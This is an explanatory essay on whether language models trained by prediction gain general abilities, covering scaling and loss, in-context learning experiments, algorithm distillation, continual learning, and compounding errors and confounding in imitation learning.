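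Later results are also mixed. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) cites evidence that pretraining on molecules can make a model worse at a later task, and that more pretraining data may not reliably help when that data differs greatly from the task. In an experiment with two GPT-3 models, described in *Transfer learning and generalization qua capability*, training on one task improved performance on another more for the smaller model than for the larger one, though the larger one may have had less room to improve. The self-play experiment by Cowsik and colleagues is more favorable to Branwen's argument, since training on the output of small programs improved prediction of English, images and music.

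The distance between tasks therefore seems to matter a great deal. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports a clear success with closely related tasks. Models trained to predict recordings of human games also got better at puzzles that require finding the right moves. They improved before any practice, and kept improving as training increased from about 200 million to 52 billion tokens.

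### Does lower loss bring more ability?

Among models trained on the same corpus, loss and ability are strongly linked. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that models with the same loss had about the same abilities, even when they differed in size, training settings, architecture or the way they split text into tokens. Qin and colleagues found the same for repeated and paraphrased text. Across all their runs, a single curve predicted a model's scores on tests of reading and common sense from its loss alone. Their models were too small to solve mathematics or programming problems, so for those they measured the probability a model gave to the correct answer.

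Researchers can also forecast ability directly from computing power. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits a simple power law to accuracy on twelve tests, using 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. The law works best when the ratio of tokens to parameters stays the same, which it would not if GPT-3 were made larger without adding data.

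Forecasts for individual tasks are much less reliable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalysed existing results and found that performance followed a neat linear trend in only 39% of cases. Small changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. One reason, according to work cited in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), is that accuracy depends only on a model's top answer. As with the presidents, the right answer can rise steadily from tenth place to second without affecting the score, which then jumps when the right answer reaches first.

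Small differences in loss can also point the wrong way:

- In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), some models with a lower loss did worse on reasoning tasks after further training. The weight decay that gives the lowest loss is therefore not always the best choice.
- In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026), a network with 64 wide layers had a clearly lower training loss than one with 256 narrow layers, but did slightly worse on tasks. This gives a little support to Byrnes's emphasis on the learner.
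- Reed and colleagues didn't report Gato's loss on held-out data, because it was a poor guide to how well Gato did on the held-out tasks.

The enlarged GPT-3 would lower its loss by only about 0.05 nats. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), a difference of that size between models with 150 million parameters corresponded to one or two percentage points of average accuracy. The same drop could matter more near the lowest achievable loss, if Branwen is right about the last bits, but nothing in these results suggests that such a small drop would turn GPT-3 into a general problem solver.

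### Forecasts that time has overtaken

Nostalgebraist's forecast about larger language models has failed badly if applied to language models in general. Nostalgebraist expected them to be useful but "banal", automating routine work with text. They would remain relatively weak at abstract reasoning, and wouldn't be smart in any way that GPT-2 wasn't. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* pointed out that GPT-3 got only 35% on conceptual physics questions where guessing would get 25%, but models now answer such questions easily. It also said that a completely different architecture would probably soon replace transformers, which are still the standard design.

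More optimistic forecasts were more accurate. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, a 2021 exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Richard Ngo expected AI to become superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of research. Yudkowsky regarded GPT-3 as a shallow memoriser of patterns, but he could easily imagine an AI that proved the Riemann hypothesis. AI has since solved longstanding problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture.

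These successes come from models that also practised, so they don't refute the narrower claim that prediction alone stops short of reasoning. *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024) describes growing optimism, after earlier doubts, that language models can reason generally, based on results from OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained with reinforcement learning. Branwen's 2020 essay asked whether GPT-3 would lead to much larger models, trained on text, images and video, at the core of an agent that practises thousands of tasks. In 2025 Branwen added the answer "Roughly, yes", though in 2020 Branwen had also thought GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race.

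## Can a model with frozen weights learn something new while it runs?

When DeepMind published Gato in 2022, readers on an online forum argued about whether it could be more than a mimic. One reader objected that Gato's weights can't change unless somebody supplies training data, and that Gato doesn't produce any of its own. Another replied that frozen weights "do not preclude runtime learning", and that some of Gato's training tasks had been designed to teach this kind of adaptation. The first reader then narrowed the objection, saying that Gato could take in only about a thousand tokens at a time, so anything it learned while running would soon drop out of its input.

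The second reader was right that a frozen model can learn from its input, and researchers now know a fair amount about which training data produce this ability. The reply about Gato's short input is harder to answer because it concerns how much a model can learn this way and whether the model retains any of it.

### Learning a line from a few points

A fixed formula can give better answers as more data goes into it. The formula for an average never changes, but its result usually gets closer to the true mean as more measurements come in. In-context learning works the same way, except that training has to find the formula because nobody writes it down.

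Suppose that each task is a line through the origin, y = wx, with its own slope w, and that each measured y is off by a random error of about 0.5. A network has trained on many such lines and its weights are now frozen. It receives pairs of numbers from a line it has never seen, with a slope of 1.5, and has to predict y at x = 2, where the right answer is 3. If the slopes in training were spread around zero with a variance of 1, the best possible estimate of the slope is

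w = Σxy / (Σx² + 0.25)

The sums run over the pairs received so far, and 0.25 is the variance of the errors. This constant pulls the estimate towards zero, but its effect shrinks as more pairs arrive.

| Latest pair (x, y) | Estimated slope | Prediction at x = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1.2) | 0.96 | 1.92 |
| (−1, −1.9) | 1.38 | 2.76 |
| (2, 3.1) | 1.49 | 2.98 |

A network that computes this formula gets better with each pair, though its parameters don't change. The earlier pairs are still in its input, and it uses all of them to compute each answer.

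But a network could also do well in training by memorising. If it had trained on only three lines, with slopes of −1, 0.5 and 2, it could store those slopes and check which one fits the pairs best. On the new line it would choose 2 and predict 4. By the third pair it would give 2 a probability of more than 99.99%, and further pairs wouldn't correct the error, because the true slope, 1.5, isn't one of the three it stored.

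### How varied the training data must be

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues gave small transformers a harder version of this problem, with eight input numbers instead of one and up to 16 examples of each task. Networks trained on about 64 tasks or fewer behaved like the memoriser, doing well on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, the networks began to outperform the memoriser on new ones. Training on more examples of the same tasks pushed a network towards memorising if the number of tasks was below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768, and towards the general formula if it was above.

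This is surprising because memorising would have given a lower training loss. A network trained on 32,768 tasks got about 3,900 sequences from each, so it had plenty of opportunity to memorise them. The threshold also rose slowly as the problem got harder, roughly doubling each time the number of inputs doubled, while the range of possible tasks grew exponentially.

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues found a similar pattern with images in an earlier paper, *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022). They made thousands of tasks from one collection of handwritten digits by shuffling the pixels in a different random way for each task and reassigning the labels, so that a 3 might count as a 7. When trained on few tasks, the transformer memorised them all and gained nothing from the examples in its input. With more tasks, it used the examples to identify which training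 task it was facing, which helped only on tasks it had seen. With at least 8,192 tasks, it also learned new ones from examples.

They then gave the frozen transformer 99 labelled images and asked it to label one more. The table compares it with a network trained in the ordinary way, by updating its weights after each example. Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

| Test images | Frozen transformer | Ordinary weight updates |
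| --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 74% | 70% |
| Clothing | 62% | 51% |
| Japanese characters | 53% | 38% |
| Small colour photographs | 19% | 15% |
| House numbers | 15% | 10% |

The transformer had trained only on digits, so its scores on clothing and Japanese characters are evidence that it had learned how to learn. Those scores are low by the standards of image recognition, though, and it barely learned at all on photographs and house numbers. The networks were limited most by the size of the memory they could consult when making a prediction, not by their number of parameters.

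Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, dispute Raventós and colleagues' finding that above the threshold, networks only move closer to the general formula. They found that networks slowly drift back towards memorising even with many tasks, though mainly in a simpler problem, estimating the mix of colours in an urn from the balls drawn so far. They argue that training favours simple solutions at first, and the general formula is simpler than a long list. But the list fits the training data slightly better, and with enough training that advantage outweighs its complexity. A model of this trade-off with only three fitted constants predicted the networks' outputs very accurately.

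The disagreement may matter little in practice. The time before memorising takes over grows faster than the number of tasks, and with enough tasks the list and the formula give nearly the same predictions, so the model might never switch to memorising. The effect of size is more worrying for anyone who hopes to get generality by enlarging a model trained on fixed data. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorise more, and in Raventós and colleagues' smaller networks, extra size raised the number of tasks needed to generalise.

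Nobody designed GPT-3's training text as a set of tasks, so these experiments don't explain why it learned from examples. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, suspected that the statistics of language were responsible. A rare surname may appear ten times in one news story and then not again for a million pages. Looking back at how the story has used the name helps a model much more than storing it in the weights.

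One experiment used handwritten characters from many alphabets to test whether a trained network could learn new labels from examples in its input. Each training sequence showed eight characters with their labels, then a ninth for the network to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could have memorised them all. In some sequences, the ninth character had already appeared three times among the first eight, so the network could also find its label by looking back. Training on more of these sequences made the network better at labelling characters it had never seen, with labels assigned at random. Raising the number of different characters from 100 to 1,600 also helped, because each one became rarer.

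In most runs, a network that learned well from its input was worse at remembering fixed labels, and the ability to learn from input sometimes faded as training went on. Both abilities appeared together only when a few characters were very common and most were rare, in about the same proportions as words in natural languages. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads one item at a time and keeps a fixed-size memory, never learned from their input on the same data.

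These results mean that offline training can produce a model that can learn while it runs as well as store facts, if the recorded data is varied enough. They don't show how much text is enough. As Raventós and colleagues point out, it isn't clear how to divide a language corpus into tasks, let alone count them.

### Learning from trial and error

In all of these experiments, someone else supplies the right answers. Learning from one's own attempts is harder, and Gato couldn't do it. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to the recordings Gato was trained on. The specialists that Gato imitated had already mastered their tasks, so the recordings contained hardly any examples of improvement. Gato's input was also shorter than a single episode of most tasks, so it couldn't show improvement from one attempt to the next.

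Their method, Algorithm Distillation, records the whole learning process instead:

1. An ordinary reinforcement learning program learns each of many tasks from scratch, and the researchers save every observation, action and reward, from the first clumsy attempts to the last skilled ones.
2. A transformer trains to predict the next action in these histories from a long stretch of what came before. To predict well, it has to anticipate that the player will soon be slightly better.
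3. The researchers freeze the transformer and give it a new task. It chooses its own actions, and the results go into its input.

One test, Dark Room, hides a goal in a grid of 81 squares. The player sees only its own position and has 20 steps per attempt. In a harder version, the player must find an invisible key and then an invisible door. This makes 6,561 possible tasks, and the transformer trained on fewer than 2,000 of them. In both versions, the frozen transformer improved over successive attempts to near the best possible score. It also learned from images to find a hidden platform in a 3D maze, scoring within 13% of a system that had been trained for a billion steps.

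A second transformer, trained in the same way but only on expert play, failed to explore in most of the tests. The difference was clearest when Laskin and colleagues gave both transformers a record of mediocre play to start from. The one trained on experts stayed at roughly that level, while the one trained on learners kept improving. Improving this way required an input long enough to hold two to four attempts.

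So Gato's frozen weights weren't what prevented it from learning by trial and error. But it is less clear that the new transformers had copied a learning algorithm in any deep sense, because a player could do well in Dark Room by searching the squares in order and going back to the one that gave a reward. The transformer also needed less experience than its teacher, mostly because of how the histories were recorded. The teacher ran up to 100 players at once, and the transformer imitated one of them. In another test, the researchers kept only every tenth attempt, so the recorded learner seemed to improve faster than it had. The teachers still reached slightly higher final scores.

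Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, worked out that a perfect student of this kind would infer from its history which task it probably faces, then act as the teacher would at that point in learning the task. By this result, the perfect student matches its teacher but doesn't surpass it.

To handle short inputs, they also added a second transformer that compresses old experience into a memory of fixed size. In one test, the player chose between slot machines with unknown payouts, and meaningless steps interrupted the game halfway. A standard transformer with a short input lost the earlier results and had to explore again. One with a long input did well with interruptions of 50 steps, the length used in training, but much worse at 100 and 200. The version with compressed memory did about as well as the original algorithm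 at every length.

The choice of training histories also affects what the student learns about change. According to the survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), if every recorded task stays the same from beginning to end, the student may learn to keep trusting whatever worked before. That would be a serious fault in a job that lasts for months.

### Byrnes's argument

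In 2026 Steve Byrnes returned to his 2020 doubts about transformers with a narrower argument. He thinks discussions of continual learning set the standard too low by treating it as a problem of losing track of information. His central examples of continual learning are the human brain and AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by playing itself. Such systems acquire new ways of understanding the world, build each one on the last, from nothing to expertise, and work out things that nobody has shown them. He argues that a notebook could not replace the twenty years in which a 15-year-old becomes a 35-year-old world expert, and that GPT-2 could not become GPT-5 through anything placed in its context window (the input a model can take at once).

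Byrnes's main example is a deep Q network, a program that learns video games by trial and error and changes its weights as it plays. Developers train a transformer to predict the moves of one such network as it learns the Atari game Breakout over a million steps, from random play to skilled play. They then freeze the transformer's weights and let it keep playing. Byrnes accepts that the transformer can copy the skill shown in its training data. But the deep Q network would keep improving over the next ten million moves, and might discover strategies it had not used during the first million steps, while he thinks the transformer would do neither.

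He attributes this to what each kind of imitator can represent. He contrasts the transformer with Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that considers every possible program and would need unlimited computing power.

| | Solomonoff induction | A transformer that predicts the next action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible explanations | Every program a computer could run | Whatever one pass through a trained transformer can compute |
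| What it imitates | A deep Q network, including the rule that changes its weights | The same |
| Result with unlimited data | The deep Q network itself | The closest match that a pass through a transformer can give |

The ideal imitator would keep improving, because it would have found the learning rule and could run it. To do the same, the transformer would have to use only its activations to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes in another network. Byrnes considers this impossible in practice, because the only realistic way to find out what those changes would do is to make them, and a system that makes them is itself learning rather than imitating a learner.

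Byrnes applies the same reasoning to people. A language model can imitate someone called Joe as he is today or after a month of studying category theory, because plenty of people have written at both levels. But it can't imitate the month of study in a way that would carry over to a field that doesn't exist yet. People sealed in a data centre for a hundred years would come out with new sciences and new schools of philosophy. Byrnes doesn't think longer inputs alone would let language models do the same, though Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that they might be enough.

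Byrnes says his argument isn't meant to show that language models are stupid or that they can't lead to superintelligence, and he leaves aside how far today's leading models depend on imitation. He allows that in-context learning can reproduce a small number of weight updates, so a frozen model might match what people could learn in a minute. He also expects somebody to achieve continual learning with code that changes the weights.

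### Where the replies succeed

One reader suggested that in-context learning approximates Bayesian inference, which weighs every available hypothesis by how well it fits the evidence. If so, the only obstacle might be capacity, and a developer could get around it by training what the model learned into its weights before the context filled up. Byrnes answered that Bayesian inference can find only the hypotheses it starts with, and that the right one is far outside a transformer's range. The line example illustrates his point, since no number of pairs would lead the memoriser to a slope of 1.5. But the point isn't decisive, because a model's range can be wider than its examples. The networks that trained on enough lines found slopes that weren't in their training data, although all their answers were still lines.

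Other readers blamed the transformer rather than imitation. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, 96 in GPT-3, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. One reader pointed out that this limits it to roughly as many successive learning steps as it has layers, however long the input is. Learning takes successive steps because each correction depends on the result of the last. A recurrent network doesn't have this limit because it carries its memory forward at every step.

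A reader suggested something similar to Byrnes, citing *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025), which trains a recurrent model on learning histories. Byrnes agreed that a recurrent network with a billion numbers in its memory could in principle imitate another network's billion weights, but he didn't believe that training would ever find such a solution or that the solution would run efficiently. He also noted that none of the four learning curves he looked at showed the student doing better than the teacher's performance recorded in the student's input.

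There is some evidence that activations can carry out updates like a deep Q network's. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites recent analyses that connect temporal-difference learning, the rule behind deep Q networks, to particular arrangements of a transformer's weights. These analyses cover only the part of the rule that estimates how much reward a given way of acting will bring. They also show that suitable weights exist, but not that ordinary training on recordings would find them over millions of steps.

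The longest exchange was about whether a model can learn by writing notes to itself. A current model can write out its reasoning and read it back, which returns conclusions from its last layer to its first, so the number of layers no longer limits how many steps it can take. One reader argued that a model could explain a new concept to itself in words that its early layers can use, then build on the explanation. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which a model whose training text contained nothing about linear algebra is given several textbooks on the subject as input. He predicts that it couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the books, because a sentence about eigenvectors makes no sense to a reader who doesn't understand matrices, and the model starts each new token with the same weights. Its own notes wouldn't solve this, since it would read them with those weights too.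 A human student with the same books would need weeks or months, but her brain would change as she studied, so a page that meant nothing to her in the first week would make sense in the fifth.

This goes too far in one respect, because a model that has written a correct explanation of matrices only has to understand it for each later token, not rediscover the idea. Explanations vary in how much work they save, and the reader thought that practice could teach models to write better ones. Byrnes's strongest point is that some ideas rest on so many other new ideas that no explanation would be short enough to grasp in a single pass. Neither side had measurements, and Byrnes said that nobody had done the experiment.

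The limited evidence is mixed. Byrnes observed that developers spend billions of dollars a year on training data, and that models do worst on private software whose many interlocking parts appear nowhere on the internet. Both facts fit his view that understanding comes almost entirely from training. He also cited mathematicians' impression that language models hadn't produced useful new concepts. Models have since solved longstanding problems in mathematics, which weakens that evidence, though a model can sometimes solve an old problem with ideas it already has. The ARC-AGI-3 results also show learning in context that goes well beyond the minute that Byrnes allowed.

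Byrnes might answer that the games require no deep new concepts. When a reader pointed out that models could do programming tasks that take people eight hours, he said that someone who had read two billion lines of code could do them without learning anything. That is plausible, but it makes the claim hard to test, because any success can count as a new combination of old knowledge. He did propose one fair test for models trained to imitate learners. Researchers could cut off the recordings well before the teacher reaches its best performance and see whether the student keeps improving. A reader thought that a follow-up to the image experiments by Kirsch and colleagues had already shown this, but agreed after checking the graph that it hadn't. A student that passed would refute the strict form of the argument. So far, students in published experiments have mostly stayed within what their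 teachers did.

### Notes and retrieval

The most common way to make learning last is to save text without changing the weights. The software around a model stores notes, past conversations or documents, searches them when a new request arrives, and adds the most relevant ones to the model's input. The imagined system that had forgotten a lawyer's case by Tuesday could then read a summary of it before answering.

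GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed that what the software saves can make a large difference. Keeping notes useful for months is harder than keeping memory within a single game. A person or program has to decide what to save, the search has to find it later, and the results have to fit in the model's input.

A note also helps only a model that can understand it. One of Byrnes's critics asked why filling a database with the contents of a thousand unwritten textbooks wouldn't count as learning. Byrnes asked the critic to imagine Grog, an adult from 30,000 BC, using such a database to design a cheaper laser scanner. Grog would look up the safety limit for a pulsed laser without knowing what a laser was. Current models already understand lasers, so the comparison is unfair to them, but it would be fair to a model facing a science invented after its training. Such a database may be enough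 for most jobs, since a new employee mainly has to learn who does what and how the firm does things, and needs few concepts that nobody has written about.

Cartridges, a related technique from 2025, stores each document as a compact set of activations instead of words. It trains these activations in advance until the model responds as though it had the whole document in its input. This saves memory, but the model's weights don't change.

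### Changing the weights during use

Test-time training updates a model's weights while it works on a task. The software turns the task's examples into a small training set, often by creating variations of them, and briefly trains the model before it answers. The best 2024 entry on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles used this method. But if the developer restores the original weights after each puzzle, which makes sense when the puzzles are unrelated, the model is no better prepared for the next one.

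Doc-to-LoRA, which the Japanese company Sakana AI published in February 2026, lets a model use a new document without being trained on it. It builds on LoRA, a method that leaves a model's large tables of weights unchanged and adds a small correction to each. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA writes the correction as the product of two thin tables, say 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which together have only 65,536 numbers. Developers normally find those numbers through many rounds of training. Sakana trained a second network to read a document and produce them at once, so the model can then use the document without having it in the input.

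A reader offered this as evidence against Byrnes, who called it a cool idea but said it didn't meet his definition. It does answer the complaint that nothing a model encounters in use can change its weights. But it's unclear whether it could add a new field of knowledge, because the second network learned to write corrections from a fixed set of examples. As with the frozen networks that learned lines, the question is how far its skill extends beyond its training. Another reader asked whether much larger corrections, perhaps as large as the model itself, would have room for new fields. They would help only if the second network could also produce the right content for them.

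### Forgetting

Any method that changes the weights can also damage what the network has already learned. If a network learns one task and then trains only on another, its performance on the first often collapses, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This usually happens because the network learns the tasks one after the other, not because it lacks the capacity for both. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* points out that the same networks typically do well on both tasks when they train on them together. While the network trains on the second task, each update reduces the error on that task, but the loss doesn't include the error on the first.

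The simplest remedy is to mix old data into the new training. This worked for the artificial sequences that Stern and colleagues used. But it requires keeping the old data and training on it again, which is expensive for a model that learned from trillions of tokens and awkward for one that should update every day.

In *Automating Continual Learning*, Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023) trained networks that modify themselves as they process input. The networks saw sequences of tasks, and the training objective rewarded good performance on the old tasks as well as the new. This largely stopped them from forgetting earlier tasks within a single input, as such networks otherwise do, much as ordinary networks forget when their weights are trained on new tasks. The result suggests that a system can learn how to retain things if its training objective rewards retention, which next-token prediction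 does only indirectly.

### What systems in use do now

The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, and states that most current AI systems don't have this ability built in. Many products partly compensate by saving text. Coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code read a file of standing instructions at the start of each session, and the user or the model can add to it. Other products store a user's preferences, or written procedures for common tasks. By default, the text saved for one customer doesn't help other customers.

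Leading systems still rarely update their weights during use. It is often unclear what a model should learn from work that nobody graded, and careless updates make it worse at other things. But Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trains its Composer model on data from real use and has released updates as often as every five hours, although each version is frozen while people are using it.

Other developers do something similar over months by training each new version partly on what they learned from the last. One of Byrnes's readers suggested treating the whole series of models as the learner, with the developers as part of how it learns. On that view, ChatGPT has learned a good deal from its mistakes since 2022, even though no single copy of it has.

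## Can a learner that only watches find out how to act?

Frozen weights would matter less if a model had already learned how to act during training. But a learner that only watches sees what other people did and what happened to them, not what its own choices would have led to. As a result, its small errors may lead it into situations that the recordings don't cover, and it may draw the wrong conclusions from them about what an action causes.

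### Small errors that add up

Suppose a network learns to drive from recordings of a careful driver who keeps the car in the middle of the lane. The network steers slightly wrong, and the car drifts towards the verge. The recordings show almost no driving there, so the network's next error is likely to be larger. A language model faces the same change of conditions, because in training it always predicts from text that a person wrote, but in use it also predicts from its own words.

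In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) analyze how badly a learner that imitates an expert can perform. They consider a task of T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1. In situations from the expert's recordings, the learner chooses differently from the expert at a fraction e of the steps.

1. Over T steps along the expert's path, the learner makes eT wrong choices on average, so the chance of at least one is no more than eT.
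2. After a wrong choice the learner may be somewhere unfamiliar. At worst it then pays the full cost at every remaining step, which adds at most T.
3. The expected extra cost is therefore at most eT × T, or eT².

The result is better if an expert corrects the learner in the situations that the learner itself reaches. Let e now be the learner's error rate in those situations, and let u be the most that one wrong choice can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Suppose the expert makes every choice in a run of T steps, and we then let the learner make the first choice, then the first two, and so on until it makes all T. Each change replaces one expert choice with one of the learner's. The two choices differ with probability e, and a difference adds at most u to the loss, so the T changes together add at most ueT on average.

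With an error rate of one in 10,000 and u equal to 5, the two bounds are:

| Steps | Highest possible cost | Bound when learning from recordings | Bound when an expert corrects the learner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5 |

At 10,000 steps, the bound for a learner trained only on recordings equals the highest possible cost, so it guarantees nothing. But correction helps only when the learner can recover from its mistakes. If one wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, u is about as large as T and correction loses its advantage.

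These are worst cases, but some tasks come close to them. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence task in which a predictor is wrong 1% of the time when it always sees the correct previous output. By their formula, the same predictor makes about 29 mistakes in 100 steps when it has to continue from its own outputs, rather than the one mistake its 1% error rate would suggest.

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger, lets the learner act and has an expert label each situation the learner reaches with the right choice. The developer adds these labels to the dataset, retrains the learner and repeats the process. The researchers found that DAgger did better than earlier methods at a car-racing game and Super Mario Bros. But it needs an expert available throughout training, which a fixed dataset can't provide.

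### When the gap disappears

For more than a decade, many researchers took the T² bound as a reason to expect imitation from recordings to fail on long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the problem can disappear without any interaction. Their result requires several conditions:

- The learner trains on the logarithmic loss, as language models do, and not on a count of wrong choices.
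- Some setting of the learner's parameters would reproduce the expert exactly.
- The same parameters choose the action at every step.
- The total reward for a run stays within a fixed range, R, however long the run is. A task that the learner either passes or fails has an R of 1.
- The expert always makes the same choice in the same situation.

If the learner picks from M candidate policies after seeing n complete recordings, its expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

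8 × R × ln(2M/d) / n

where d is the chance that the guarantee fails. The number of steps doesn't appear. With a million candidates, 10,000 recordings and a d of 5%, the learner's success rate on a pass-or-fail task is at most 1.4 percentage points below the expert's, whether the task takes a hundred steps or a hundred thousand.

The proof is based on whole runs instead of single steps. Until the learner first departs from the expert, both follow the same path. The chance of a departure during a run is therefore the same whether the expert or the learner is in control, so the expert's recordings are enough to estimate it. Training on the logarithmic loss keeps that chance low over complete runs. A departure may still be disastrous, but it can't reduce the total reward by more than R.

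If reward builds up at every step, the shortfall grows in proportion to T, a rate people had thought only interactive methods could achieve. Foster and colleagues also proved that, under their conditions, no interactive method can do better on every problem.

In Foster and colleagues' experiments, the imitator had the same design as the expert, so an exact match was possible. Longer runs didn't noticeably worsen the imitator's performance when it controlled a walking stick figure or played the Atari game BeamRider, but they did when it had to close a series of open brackets in the right order. The researchers attribute this to the expert, which needs a more complicated network to handle longer bracket sequences.

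The guarantee is weaker for text because human writers don't always make the same choice in the same situation. The length of a pass-or-fail task still doesn't matter, but the learner's shortfall may shrink only with the square root of the number of recordings, so cutting it tenfold can take a hundred times as many recordings.

### Imperfect experts and imperfect copies

The condition that the learner can reproduce the expert exactly is the most likely to fail in practice. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that when no setting of a model's parameters matches the source of its text, the quality of what it generates can get worse with length again. In the experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), imitators of simulated animals and humanoids also did worse over longer runs, more likely because of a mismatch between learner and expert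 than because of a lack of recordings. No language model can reproduce everyone who has written for the web, so this limit probably applies to text.

Experts also make mistakes. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider an expert whose choice is replaced by noise with probability η at each step. They ask how many recordings a learner needs to perform as well as the expert would without the noise. If the learner has only recordings, the number grows as (1 − η)^−(T+2) for a task of T steps. When η is 1%, that factor is 2.8 for 100 steps but about 24,000 for 1,000, because almost every long recording contains a mistake. If the learner can instead act for itself and ask the noisy expert for advice along the way, the number of rounds it needs grows no faster than T².

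Sriraman and colleagues trained small models to add 31 numbers and give the remainder after division by 7. When the teacher's choices contained 20% noise, models that got feedback on their own attempts did much better than models that imitated recordings. Without the noise, the two methods worked about equally well. Typos and wrong steps in human text could have a similar effect. However, the experiment sets a demanding standard, since the learner has to outperform the teacher it sees.

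The difficulty is worse for robots. A language model can choose exactly the same token as a person, but a robot never turns a wheel by exactly the same angle, so it departs from the expert at the first step. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that a simple imitator's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that naturally damps disturbances. Cutting movements into tokens, as Gato's developers did, doesn't fully solve the problem. According to *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026), the rounding errors can still add up in proportion to the number of steps.

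Robot developers have remedies that need no live expert. Simchowitz and colleagues found that it helps to predict several actions at a time and carry them out as a block. They also proved that plain imitation works if the recordings cover a wide enough range of situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a comparison in which imitating human recordings solved robot tasks that the tested reinforcement learning methods could not. It advises developers to look for gaps in their data before blaming imitation itself.

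Compounding error is therefore a real problem for learning from recordings, but it doesn't prove that such learning can't work. For text, the logarithmic loss and exact tokens help, while slips and imperfect copying make the problem worse. For both text and robots, it matters which situations the recordings cover. A corpus that includes people getting into difficulty and recovering gives the learner some of what DAgger would have supplied.

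### What went together and what would follow

More coverage doesn't help if the recordings omit something that influenced both the actions and the results. Suppose a hospital has records of 500 severely ill patients and 500 mildly ill ones. Doctors gave a drug to 400 of the severely ill patients but only 100 of the mildly ill ones. The table shows how many recovered.

| | Severe | Mild | Everyone |
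| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the drug | 200 of 400 (50%) | 90 of 100 (90%) | 290 of 500 (58%) |
| Without it | 30 of 100 (30%) | 320 of 400 (80%) | 350 of 500 (70%) |

The drug helps both groups. If all 1,000 patients took it, 70% would recover, against 55% if none did. But if the records didn't include severity, a learner would see only the last column. It would correctly predict that patients on the drug recover less often, and if it acted on this prediction, it would withhold the drug. A million more records of the same kind wouldn't correct this mistake, because a harmful drug given to patients at random could produce the same totals. Severity is called a confounder because it affects both the treatment and the outcome.

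The same gap can make a model mistake its own outputs for evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is opens that box. A model trains on many recordings of this, none of which include the tip. It learns to predict the recordings as well as possible without the tip, giving each box a 50% chance of being opened and, once the expert has opened one, predicting a prize with certainty.

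Now the model takes the expert's place. It picks a box at random and then, by the same reasoning, is certain it will find the prize. The right probability is still 50%, because the model's choice, unlike the expert's, contains no information about the boxes. Ortega and colleagues call this false certainty self-delusion.

The effect can outweigh real evidence. In another of their examples, an expert knows which of five slot machines is best and chooses it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. The best machine pays out on 75% of plays and the others on 25%. A model that imitates this expert tries machine 3 and wins nothing. That loss should cut the odds that machine 3 is best to a third of their previous value. But in the recordings, the expert is six times as likely to choose machine 3 when it is the best one as when it isn't, so if the model also counts its own choice as evidence,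 the odds double despite the loss.

Ortega and colleagues ran this model three times, for twenty rounds each, and it settled on a wrong machine twice. In one of those runs it chose the same machine 19 times, though it won only five times. When they had the model learn only from the payouts and not from its own choices, it settled on the best machine in all three runs. Three runs are very few, but the arithmetic explains the result.

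For a language model, the hidden information might be what a writer knew or intended. *Shaking the foundations* opens with an imaginary conversation in which a model acting as a fast-food assistant says that cheeseburgers are on the menu. When the customer corrects it, it agrees that the menu is tacos, but it goes back to cheeseburgers when asked again. People who say what is on a menu have usually read it, so the model treats its own sentence as if it came from someone who had read the menu.

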